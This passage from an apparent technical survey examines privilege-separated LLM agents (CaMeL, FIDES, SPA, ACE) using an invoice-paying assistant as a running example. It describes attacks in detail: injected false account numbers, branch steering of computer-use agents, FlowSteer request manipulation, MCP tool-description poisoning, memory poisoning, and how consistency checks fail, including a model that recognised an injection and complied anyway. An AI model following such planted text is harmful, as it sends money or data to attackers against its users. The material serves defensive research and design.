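A developer can often replace such a request with a menu of actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a reader that chooses between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. The sender of the email being read can then pick any item on the menu, so it should contain only actions the user would let a stranger trigger.

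### Planning for a screen the planner never sees

The invoice assistant has tools with clear names and a few arguments. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The same click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen. Such agents normally look at the screen again after every action, but quarantine doesn't allow the planner to see it.

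Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planner could still write the whole plan in advance. They adapted CaMeL's code, left out its policies, and instructed the planner to build its programs from three kinds of action:

1. **Observe.** A reader describes the screenshot or lists the text and buttons on a web page.
2. **Verify.** Another call to a reader compares this description with a condition that the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible". It answers that the condition holds, fails or is unknown.
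3. **Act.** The runtime uses the answer to choose a branch, then clicks or types at a position that a reader has located.

For example, if the task is to find a monthly weather forecast for Manchester, the program first checks whether a browser is open, then whether it shows a weather site, and then looks for a search box. The planner's standing instructions include routines for common problems such as cookie banners and failed clicks, so it doesn't have to devise new ones for each task.

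The resulting plans are much larger than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, generic instructions | Computer use, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

Roughly half of each large plan is fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion, but they make a big difference. On 60 tasks with the same reader, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 6.7% with generic instructions to 41.7% with the new method. About 24 of the 39.7 branches depend on what a reader reports, and the study found that an attacker can choose among them by using false observations.

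The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Of its 369 tasks, 339 can be scored automatically. For each of three models, Foerster and colleagues first ran an ordinary agent once on every task, with at most 15 steps. They then tested the split agent, with that model as the reader, on the tasks the ordinary agent had solved.

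| Reader | Tasks | One attempt | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it solved undefended | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | The 76 it solved undefended | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | The 60 it solved undefended | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not run |

The study's headline result is that the split agent retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This is the best-of-five figure for Claude, 62 of 109 tasks. The set contains only tasks that undefended Claude solved in a single attempt, so undefended Claude scores 100% on it. With one attempt per task, the split agent solved 31, or 28.4%.

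The lower figure better reflects what a user would experience. It is slightly harsh, because undefended Claude would probably miss some of the 109 if it tried them all again. The best-of-five figure is realistic only if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. For example, an assistant that made five attempts at paying an invoice might pay it more than once.

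The 15-step limit also lowered the baseline score. Undefended Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps, so the 109 tasks leave out many that need more steps.

The other headline result, a 19% improvement for small open models, also compares different numbers of attempts. Undefended UI-TARS scored 24.4% on the full benchmark with one attempt, and the split version scored 29.0% with three. Both figures include the 30 tasks that OSWorld can't score and counts as solved. The split version scored 22.0% on its first attempts by the same count, slightly below the undefended model.

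The choice of planner seems to matter more than the choice of reader. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the three readers scored between 65.0% and 68.3% at best of five. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners with one reader, GPT-5 solved 12 of 17 tasks and the two weakest planners solved four each, though 17 tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

They also adapted FIDES to the same tasks. With every result hidden, its planner couldn't react to the screen, so they let it see the answers to yes-or-no questions. A planner could in principle reconstruct the whole screen by asking enough of these, so they limited it to 15 actions on the screen, 70 calls in total and five uses of any one stored result. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, this stepwise version solved 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% with the best of five attempts, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the plan written in advance.

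Token use differed far more. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts for the defended agents, the upfront plan used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the stepwise plan used 29.6 times as many. At the providers' prices, the upfront plan cost $5.40 and the stepwise plan cost $76.07. The stepwise planner uses so many tokens because it rereads the whole history before every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a planner called n times reads n(n + 1)/2 such amounts, which is 15 for five calls and 2,485 for seventy. A stepwise invoice assistant, with about five calls, would therefore have much less overhead.

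### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is closer to the invoice assistant. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office suite, Slack, travel booking and banking). It automatically checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether an attacker's planted instruction succeeded. The table shows how many tasks agents with privilege separation completed without an attack in two studies from 2025 and 2026.

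| Study and model | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent | 84.3% |
| | Stepwise, untrusted results always hidden | 46.5% |
| | FIDES without policies | 60.6% |
| | FIDES with policies | 50.0% |
| Girrens and Wang, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA without flow checks | 53.0% |
| | SPA with flow checks | 29.0% |

The GPT-4o figures are simple averages over the four settings, while Girrens and Wang give more weight to settings with more attacks, so small differences between studies mean little. Every separated agent in the GPT-4o tests completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. CaMeL also completed far fewer when Hu and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

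In these tests, FIDES could also open a variable and read the untrusted text in full, which makes it partly a replanning agent. Reading that text let it complete more tasks than the stepwise planner that always hid untrusted results, but also exposed it to attacks. With policies off, attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES and never against the stepwise planner. With policies on, no attack succeeded against any of them. Costa and colleagues left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of this evaluation, so it doesn't show how many tasks those answers would recover.

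On the banking tasks, which are the most relevant to the invoice assistant, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% and FIDES with policies completed 52.5%. Costa and colleagues class 43.8% of the banking tasks as data dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which raises the same problem as "do what the email asks". A company could avoid some of this drop in completed tasks by rewording its requests, for instance to include the amount and the supplier, as the user in the invoice example does.

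A better planner would recover some of the lost tasks. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, the share of travel tasks that FIDES with policies completed rose from 41% to 68%, mainly because o1 handled variables better. None of these studies ran AgentDojo with a leading model of 2026, so their figures may understate what a split agent could now do.

But a better planner would not help with tasks that the rules forbid. In SPA, about 81% of runs reached execution without flow checks, and only 37% did with them. The checker rejected the plan in about 53% of runs, typically because the plan would have passed untrusted content to a tool that requires trusted input. The checks cut successful attacks from four in 949 runs to none. A checker would reject the invoice program above for the same reason if the payment tool accepted only trusted account numbers, because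 the program takes the account number from an email.

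## Checking every other input that can steer the planner

A planner that never sees an email can still write a bad plan if an attacker can change something else that it reads. Besides the user's request (q), a planner usually receives the operator's standing instructions (I), the names and descriptions of its tools (T), memory from earlier requests (M) and messages from other agents (A). The probability that it writes a given plan π depends on all of them:

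Pr[π | q, I, T, M, A]

Wu and colleagues' guarantee for f-secure covers changes to untrusted data that the runtime hides from the planner, but not changes an attacker makes to one of the inputs above. For example, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) points out that f-secure trusts tool descriptions without checking them. A developer therefore has to find out who can write to each input, then either keep outsiders from writing to it or limit what the planner sees of it.

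### Text in the user's request

Quarantine relies on the request containing only the user's own words, but people often paste other people's text into their requests. If the user copies the supplier's whole email into the chat and adds "please deal with this", the planner reads the email after all.

*FLOWSTEER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker can achieve through the request alone. It tests systems in which a planner divides a task among several agents and decides which of them pass results to each other. The agents exchange messages for three rounds, and a final step combines their work into an answer. The attack, FlowSteer, adds text supporting a false conclusion to the request and also uses the request to try to influence how the planner organises the work. The attacker can't alter the agents, their tools or their messages, and sees only the final answer.

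To prepare the attack, the researchers studied runs with GPT-4o mini to measure which parts of the work most influenced the answer. They then used the results to attack three other models as well. The test tasks were 108 analytical questions from the MisinfoTask benchmark and 100 cases that the researchers built from ASB, a benchmark of professional tasks. A separate model judged whether each answer matched the attacker's false conclusion. The table compares FlowSteer with two cruder attacks, and its last column gives FlowSteer's success rate against FlowGuard, the researchers' proposed defence.

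| Tasks and model | Simple false argument | Attacker's goal stated openly | FlowSteer | FlowSteer against FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MisinfoTask, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 35.2% | 65.7% | 35.2% |
| MisinfoTask, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.8% | 49.1% | 63.9% | 31.5% |
| MisinfoTask, Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.0% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| MisinfoTask, DeepSeek-V3 | 13.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% | 22.2% |
| ASB tasks, GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 27.0% |
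| ASB tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 52.0% | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| ASB tasks, Qwen 3.5 Flash | 7.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| ASB tasks, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 30.0% |

Li, Wu and colleagues present FlowSteer as an attack on how the planner organises the agents, but their own comparison suggests that the false claim matters more. Without the hints about organising the work, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 66% of the MisinfoTask cases. Adding the hints raised the rate by 6 to 11 percentage points on three models and lowered it slightly on Gemini. With Qwen, hints that pointed the opposite way worked better than the intended ones. Stating the goal openly did about as well as FlowSteer in some comparisons, but detectors caught it much more easily.

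FlowGuard uses a model to separate the task in a request from instructions about method and from claims presented as fact. It then rewrites the request in neutral terms before the planner reads it. Of the four defences tested, it kept the attack's success rate lowest in seven of the eight rows. Two of the others inspect the agents only after the planner has organised them, and they sometimes made the attack more successful. Even against FlowGuard, FlowSteer succeeded more often in every row than the simple false argument did with no defence. The researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to FlowGuard. It has an obvious weakness, because the rewriting model reads the hostile text and then passes free text to the planner.

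These rates don't carry over directly to the invoice assistant. FlowSteer's attacker writes the added text knowing the task, whereas a supplier can't know what the user will type around a pasted email. The attack also aimed at false conclusions in written answers, not at payments. Still, the results show that a planner has little protection once a stranger's text is in the request.

A developer can handle pasted text by giving the user one field for instructions and another for other people's text. The runtime stores the text from the second field as VAR1, as it would an email, and only the quarantined reader opens it. If the user pastes a long passage into the instruction field, the program can treat it as an attachment unless she confirms that she wrote it. These measures won't help if a caller posing as the supplier persuades the user to type the request for a second payment herself.

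### Tool names and descriptions

A planner needs a description of each of its tools, and the tool's supplier often writes it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the supplier's server sends a name, a free-text description and a list of arguments for each tool. The agent program usually copies all of this into the planner's input. If the company adds a currency converter to its invoice assistant, the converter's supplier can add text to the planner's input on every request, including payments that need no conversion.

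In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The agents had no quarantined reader. In each scenario, the agent had access to legitimate tools and a hostile server, and the main goal was to make it send a planted secret to the attacker. The 26 scenarios that used tool descriptions for the attack had a success rate of 27.2% across runs.

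The rate over all scenarios was 22.9%, but it varied widely between models. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In most successes, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of them, partly because many of the test tools recorded a call without sending anything. The scenarios came from published techniques, so a low score may partly reflect a model's training on similar attacks.

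The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

Watching for calls to the suspicious tool is also not enough. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes attacks in which a poisoned tool's description leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, without the agent ever calling the poisoned one. These attacks succeeded in up to 84.2% of cases. In the invoice assistant, the currency converter's description could lead the planner to misuse the payment tool even if the planner never called the converter. A tool's name alone can also attract calls. In tests with three models, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that agents called a hostile tool in 39% of cases on average when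 only its name made it attractive, compared with 59% when its description was hostile too.

A model's comments about an attack also don't reliably predict what it will do. Shaikh and Montaruli found that in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

They suggest that a framework should record a fingerprint of each tool's description when the company installs the tool, and raise an alarm if the description later changes. This catches a supplier who submits a harmless description for approval and replaces it afterwards, but not a description that was hostile from the start. They also tested a scanner that looks for suspicious text. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name.

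The company can't assume that somebody else has done this checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. Both positions are defensible for a library, but they leave the decision about trust to whoever installs the tool.

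For an assistant with a handful of tools, a simpler solution is for the developer to write the tools' names and descriptions herself and discard the supplier's. The invoice assistant's planner needs perhaps one sentence about searching the mailbox and one about making a payment. This doesn't work for a product whose users install tools that its developer has never seen.

### Planning with abstract tools

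ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, is a design for products of that kind. Its planner doesn't see the installed tools at all. It invents generic ones from the user's request, and a later stage finds installed tools that can do the same jobs. For the request to pay the supplier's 4,800-euro invoice, ACE would work roughly like this:

1. A model reads only the request and invents abstract tools such as "find an email", "extract an account number" and "make a payment". Each has a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs, but no working code.
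2. The planner writes a program that calls these abstract tools in order, in a restricted form of Python.
3. For each abstract tool, the system shortlists installed tools with similar descriptions. A second model then judges each pair separately, deciding whether this installed tool can do this abstract tool's job, and writes any translation needed between their inputs and outputs.
4. If several combinations would work, the system prefers one whose tools need fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. It picks at random if neither set of privileges is smaller.
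5. A checker looks for forbidden flows of information, and the runtime then executes the program with each tool in its own isolated environment.

A hostile description can no longer add a second payment, because the program already exists when a model first reads the description. ACE judges the pairs separately, so a tool's description isn't part of the decision about any other tool. This is meant to prevent a subtler problem, which Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from each other but lets its planner read all their descriptions. When a user asked for taxi fares from two apps, one app's description led the planner to leave out the other app.

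A tool's description can still influence whether ACE chooses that tool. Suppose a hostile add-on is described as a payment tool and passes the matching test alongside the bank's own tool. If neither needs fewer privileges, ACE chooses at random and picks the hostile one half the time. The attacker could make ACE always pick it by requesting fewer privileges than the bank's tool does. Li, Mallick and colleagues mention that a system could rank tools from trusted, signed providers first, which seems essential for anything that handles money.

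None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark made ACE call one of the attacker's tools. This is little evidence that ACE resists attacks in tool descriptions, because InjecAgent's attacks are in the results that tools return, and ACE never shows those results to a model. The evidence on descriptions is the failure of the taxi attack against ACE and the argument from ACE's design.

ACE chose the right tool and ran it without error in 75.2% of cases with its best pair of models, GPT-4o for planning and o3-mini for matching, and in 47.2% of cases with GPT-4o in both roles.

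SPA, the August 2026 design by Girrens and Wang, offers abstract tools as an option, but they worked much worse than installed tools. With GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with installed tools, 14.1% with abstract tools, and 6.7% with abstract tools and flow checks. About three quarters of the runs failed because the system couldn't match an abstract tool to an installed one, and it completed no travel tasks.

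One reason may be that AgentDojo tasks often need several tools, and one failed match stops the whole plan. ACE found the right match in 82.1% of its cases. If each match succeeded independently at that rate, all the matches in a plan with five different tools would succeed only 37% of the time (0.821⁵). SPA did worse than 37%, so its smaller model or its matching rules probably contributed too.

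SPA's attacks were also in tool results, and so few succeeded with installed tools that abstract tools had almost no room to do better. Neither study measured how often abstract tools stop hostile descriptions across a large set of attacks, but it is well documented that agents complete fewer tasks with them. The invoice assistant is better off with tool descriptions written by its developer.

### Memory and earlier turns

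If an assistant has memory, an email has more than one chance to reach the planner. Girrens and Wang give an example similar to the invoice assistant. On Monday a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday she asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If Monday's details include text from an altered email and the runtime gives them to the planner on Tuesday, that text has bypassed the quarantine.

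SPA avoids this by storing each result's value with a description and a label recording how confidential and trustworthy the value is. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description, which covers the type of data, what it represents, why the earlier plan needed it and which request produced it. The planner wrote the explanatory parts on Monday before any tool ran, so the email couldn't affect them. If the new plan needs the account number, it includes a step to fetch it, and the runtime supplies the value with Monday's label still attached.

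Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting the AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests. They planted the attacks at the start of each sequence and scored the outcome at the end.

| What the planner sees of earlier results | Flow checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
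| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Descriptions only, with abstract tools | Off | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Descriptions only, with abstract tools | On | 9.7% | 0.0% |

With installed tools and no flow checks, hiding the values lowered the task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points on average. The descriptions seem to give the planner enough information, since it fetched the right stored result in 95.4% of the cases where an earlier step had saved one. The drop was much larger on banking tasks, where the planner completed 56.2% without the values and 81.3% with them. On travel tasks it completed more without the values (70%) than with them (50%), but there were only 20 of those tasks.

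The attack figures are less informative because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when the planner could read every stored value. Girrens and Wang also say their attack was a weak test of delayed injection. The 0.2% figure includes two travel runs that the benchmark counted as successes even though SPA had rejected the plan.

Other evidence suggests that memory deserves the protection. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 study in which attackers who could only send queries planted records in an agent's memory with a success rate of 98.2%. That figure counts planted records, not harmful actions that followed. Shaikh and Montaruli report an 11.5% success rate for their memory scenarios, but each test was a single exchange, so it couldn't detect an attack that takes effect in a later one. If several employees share the invoice assistant, MINJA is a reason to give each of them a separate memory, because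 otherwise anyone who can send the assistant a request can write to the memory they all use.

The conversation is an easily overlooked form of memory. Suppose the assistant shows the user a summary of the supplier's email, and she then types "fine, pay it". Many chat programs send the whole conversation to the model at each turn, so the planner would read the summary. The runtime should keep the user's own messages in the planner's input and replace anything that came from an email with a reference. The planner then has to work out what "it" means from a description like "summary of the latest invoice". This will sometimes fail, in which case the program can ask the user to be more specific.

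### Instruction files and other agents

Many agents, especially those that write code, load instructions from a file in the folder where they work. The planner treats these instructions as coming from the operator, but other people may be able to edit the file. For example, the invoice assistant might read its payment rules from a shared folder where suppliers also upload documents. Anyone who can replace the rules file can change every plan without sending an email.

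The operator should keep such files somewhere that outsiders and the assistant itself can't write to, and have a second person review changes. Before loading a file, the runtime can also compare the file's fingerprint with that of the last approved version, as Shaikh and Montaruli propose for tool descriptions. The rules that the runtime enforces need the same care. Girrens and Wang treat SPA's labels and tool policies as trusted, and warn that mistakes in them can let unsafe plans through.

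A message from another agent is harder to classify, because an agent can pass on text it has read elsewhere. Suppose a purchasing agent reads supplier emails and asks the invoice assistant to make payments. The message comes from inside the company, but a supplier may have determined its contents. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread an attack to a whole network of agents that trust each other. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks from one agent to another succeeded in 16 of 120 runs (13.3%).

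A sensible rule is to trust a message no more than the least trusted thing its sender has read. Under this rule, the purchasing agent's messages to the invoice assistant are as untrusted as the emails. The purchasing agent could still request a payment by filling in a fixed form with a supplier number and an order number. The runtime would look both up in the company's records and start a plan that the developer wrote in advance. The planner would never read the message, but a manipulated purchasing agent could still choose a valid order that nobody meant to pay yet.

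### Mistakes without an attacker

A planner can also depart from what the user wants when all its inputs are clean. Wu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the influence of untrusted content. A planner that pays 1% of invoices twice, whatever the emails contain, satisfies the guarantee. If the company pays 50 invoices a week and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one double payment in any given week is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

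Some of these departures are errors, such as a misread request or a faulty program. Li, Mallick and colleagues run ACE's program in a container without access to files, because badly written code could otherwise overwrite something important. Other departures come from training, which may leave a model inclined to finish a job in ways the user wouldn't have approved, such as the unrequested subscription renewal in OpenAI's guide.

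An attacker can also plant examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it later meets some trigger. In all these cases, the company would see a bad plan with no hostile text in the planner's input. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks hidden in a model's weights or for harmful behaviour that no planted text had caused. Girrens and Wang exclude such failures from what SPA defends against.

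Checking inputs cannot prevent these departures. A limit outside the planner has to stop them, such as a runtime rule that rejects a second payment against the same invoice.

### An inventory for the invoice assistant

The table lists what the assistant's planner might read, assuming the company has added a memory, a shared rules file, an outside tool and a purchasing agent. It also includes the planner model itself, because whoever trained it has influenced its plans.

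| Input | Who can write to it | Trust decision | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions and shared rules file | Staff with editing rights | Trust only the last approved version | A reviewer misses a bad change, or an insider makes one |
| Request typed by the user | The user | Trust | Someone deceives the user into asking for a payment |
| Text pasted or attached by the user | Anyone | Do not trust; store it for the reader | The user pastes it as an instruction and confirms it as her own |
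| Descriptions of the mail and payment tools | The developer | Trust; discard the suppliers' versions | The developer describes a tool wrongly |
| Description of the currency converter | Its supplier | Do not trust; the developer writes a replacement | The converter returns a false exchange rate |
| Stored results | Anyone whose email the assistant has processed | Show the planner only descriptions written before the tools ran | A later payment uses the false account number |
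| Earlier conversation | The user, and anyone quoted in a reply | Keep the user's words; replace quoted content with references | The user copies a phrase from a reply into her next request |
| Errors and status reports | Anyone who can make a step fail | Show the planner nothing, or one of a few fixed codes | The attacker chooses which steps fail |
| Messages from the purchasing agent | Anyone whose text that agent has read | Do not trust; accept only a fixed form | The form names a real order that is not yet due |
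| The planner model | Its provider, and anyone who influenced the training data | Use it, but enforce limits outside it | It writes a bad plan from clean inputs |

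## Controlling the values and branches inside a fixed plan

Even a sound plan needs values, and many of them come from untrusted content. CaMeL's developers pointed out this gap in the Dual LLM pattern, and Willison, who had proposed the pattern, retells their example. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. She adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. The planner writes a plan with nothing wrong in it:

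1. Find the notes of the latest meeting.
2. Have the reader extract the name of the document.
3. Have the reader extract Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Send it to the address.

An attacker who can write to the notes can get the reader to return a different address at the third step. The runtime then carries out all five steps in the right order and sends the document to the attacker. If the attacker also gets the reader to return a different name at the second step, he can choose which document he receives.

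The false account number gets through the plan for paying the supplier in the same way. Foerster and colleagues say that splitting the agent provides control flow integrity, because the planner alone fixes the control flow. It does not provide data flow security, because untrusted content can still affect call arguments and the values that determine which branch runs.

### How labels follow a value

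To protect the values, the runtime can keep track of where each one came from. Its labels usually record integrity and confidentiality, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Integrity here means whether an outsider could have influenced the value, and confidentiality means who may read it. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities and uses them to record a value's source and its permitted readers. FIDES can mark each value as trusted or untrusted and attach a set of permitted readers. In the invoice program, the labels might look like this:

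| Value | Source | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount, 4,800 euros | The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The email | The mailbox | Untrusted | The user and the supplier |
| Whether it contains an invoice | The reader's answer | Untrusted | The user and the supplier |
| The account number | The reader's answer | Untrusted | The user and the supplier |

The runtime first attaches a label when a tool returns a result. In FIDES, one label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own. A developer could label the sender's address as trusted if the mail server has verified it, and label the text of the email, including the account number, as untrusted.

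When the program computes a new value from existing ones, the runtime combines their labels, an operation that Costa and colleagues write as ⊔. Combining trusted (T) with untrusted (U) gives untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read all of the original values may read the new one:

T ⊔ U = U

{user, supplier} ⊔ {user, finance director} = {user}

The second line would apply if the reader summarised the supplier's email together with a confidential budget. Only the user may read that summary, even though the supplier wrote the email.

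The runtime can't determine which parts of the input a model used, so it gives the model's answer the combined label of everything in the input. An answer that depends only on trusted text still counts as untrusted if the input also contained an email. FIDES uses this conservative rule, though Costa and colleagues mention research on a less conservative method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone.

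### From labels to a payment rule

Labels stop nothing until a policy uses them. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first concerns integrity, and allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. For the payment, the runtime combines the labels of the call, the amount and the account number:

T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

The result is untrusted, so the runtime refuses the payment. The second policy, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls permitted flow, concerns confidentiality. It allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

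Either policy could protect Bob's document. The integrity policy blocks the call because the address came from the notes. Permitted flow blocks it if the document's label lists only Bob and the company's staff, wherever the address came from. But permitted flow doesn't prevent a false invoice payment, because the payment loses the company money without revealing a secret. The integrity policy blocks the false account number, but it would also block the genuine one, since both come from an email.

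The assistant therefore needs a more specific rule. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, which can examine a value as well as its label. In Willison's account of CaMeL, the runtime can send an email to a known address without asking, and can ask the user to approve an unknown one. A similar policy for payments might look like this in simplified code:

```python
def payment_policy(account, amount):
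    if amount.is_trusted and account.value in accounts_on_file(SUPPLIER):
        return ALLOW
    return ASK_USER
```

The genuine account number is still untrusted, but it passes because it matches the company's records. The attacker's number matches nothing on file, so a person has to decide. This check works only if emails can't change the records. If the assistant also updates suppliers' bank details from incoming mail, the attacker can send one email to put the false number on file and a second to request payment.

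A policy can also set different requirements for different arguments. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a message's recipient must be trusted, but its text may come from a web search. For a payment, the reference printed on the bank statement could come from the email even though the account number could not.

FIDES can also record in the label how much information a value could carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a list and then free text. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no in a consequential action because it gives an attacker only one bit of influence. An account number carries too much information for this exception. But if the supplier has three accounts on file, the reader could choose one of them. A hostile email could then affect which account receives the money, but all three belong to the supplier.

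The FIDES test results provide little evidence of how well it handles false account numbers. No attack in AgentDojo succeeded with policies on, but Costa and colleagues note that these policies don't check the arguments of a tool call. Such policies stop a planner that has read an untrusted email from making a payment, but they allow a properly planned payment to use an account number from that email.

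The zero also depends on how the researchers counted successful attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after inspecting them. Across the systems they tested, they rejected apparent successes if a policy had blocked the call or deliberately allowed it, or if the attack changed some text without changing the agent's actions or revealing confidential data. Excluding such text changes is reasonable in a test of whether attackers can take over the planner, but an attack that inserts a false account number also leaves the sequence of actions unchanged.

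### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to decide which sources are trusted, which calls are consequential and how to handle exceptions. Foerster and colleagues say that writing CaMeL's policies takes expertise in the agent's domain, and that no method exists for deriving them automatically. Users also differ in what they are willing to share, so a single set of rules won't suit everyone. The researchers think a general agent would need a model trained to write its policies, though they acknowledge that it could make mistakes.

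The CaMeL paper lists the burden on users as a limitation, in a passage that Willison quotes. Users have to specify and maintain policies, and they may start approving everything if they are asked too often. Willison is uneasy about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he says he still struggles with the permission system in Amazon's cloud service.

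The invoice assistant's problem is easier because it has few tools and the company's developer can write the rules once. The choice of rule still determines how often the user has to decide. Suppose the company pays 50 invoices a week and one of them gives a new account. A policy that requires her approval for every account number taken from an email would interrupt her 50 times. If approval were required only when the account number didn't match the company's records, she would be interrupted once and would be more likely to consider the question carefully.

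Policies also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, especially if the planner isn't separated. Costa and colleagues applied labels and policies to an ordinary agent that reads everything. Once it had read one untrusted result, the runtime treated its later decisions as untrusted and blocked many of its calls. The agent completed 41.9% of AgentDojo tasks on average, about half as many as without policies and fewer than FIDES completed with policies. On the banking tasks, it completed 37.5%.

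### Branch steering

Checking a payment's arguments doesn't show whether the assistant should pay at all. In the invoice program, the assistant pays if the reader answers yes to "does this email contain an invoice?" Suppose the developer prevents payments to false account numbers by always using the account on file. The amount and the account are trusted, so the payment policy allows the call. An email without a genuine invoice could still trigger a payment of 4,800 euros to the supplier if its text leads the reader to answer yes.

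Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering, and they tested it on the computer-use agents whose plans contained about 40 branches each. Their attacker can't reach the planner but controls part of the reader's input, such as an advertisement, a forum post or a whole website. They also assume the attacker knows the user's task and the planner's available functions, and can roughly predict the plan.

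These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but Foerster and colleagues argue they are plausible. A website supports a limited number of tasks, the set of useful functions for inspecting a screen is also limited, and planners tend to write similar plans. The planner's detailed standing instructions helped it complete more tasks, but they also make its plans easier to predict.

A policy can check a payment by comparing the account number with a list, but it can't check a click this way because a click has no fixed meaning. The researchers therefore tried two forms of redundancy, in which another model checks what the reader reports. If either check detects an attack, the run stops and the user receives a record of it. They tested the checks against an attack that diverts the agent to a website the attacker controls and one that makes the agent open the wrong page on a legitimate site.

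| Check | What the second model compares | Diversion to the attacker's website | Wrong page on a legitimate site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM consistency | The reader's answer and the page's underlying structure (the DOM) | Blocked with one type of advertisement, but not with a type that gives advertisers more control | Not blocked |
| Multi-modal consensus | The reader's answer, the screenshot and the original instruction | Hard to detect without disrupting harmless tasks | Not blocked, even with settings that caused many false alarms |

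These demonstrations show that both checks can fail, but not how often they would in everyday use. The researchers also built the wrong-page attack with full access to the internals of the reader, a small open-weight model. Such an attack would probably be harder to build against a closed model.

Foerster and colleagues attribute these failures to a trade-off between coverage and utility. They measured how often the consensus check caught the diversion attack in ten runs, and how often it raised a false alarm on 17 harmless tasks. Telling the checking models to look for a narrow kind of deception limited false alarms but let other attacks through, while broader instructions led the agent to complete fewer legitimate tasks. A deceptive page element can look almost the same as an honest one, and the checking model has to rely on how the element looks. The consensus check also makes the split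 agent more expensive to run, raising its token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

The plan still limits what branch steering can achieve, because the attacker can only use actions that the planner wrote. Foerster and colleagues expect attacks to be easiest on routine steps that appear in almost every plan. They expect actions such as a transfer of funds to be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to produce several mutually consistent false answers.

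That gives the invoice assistant only limited protection, because a single email supplies both of the reader's answers. The email's author can make the reader both confirm the invoice and return an account number. A better plan would take the yes-or-no answer from another source, such as a check for an unpaid order for 4,800 euros from this supplier in the company's purchasing system. The email's author couldn't influence that answer unless he could also change the purchasing records.

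### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

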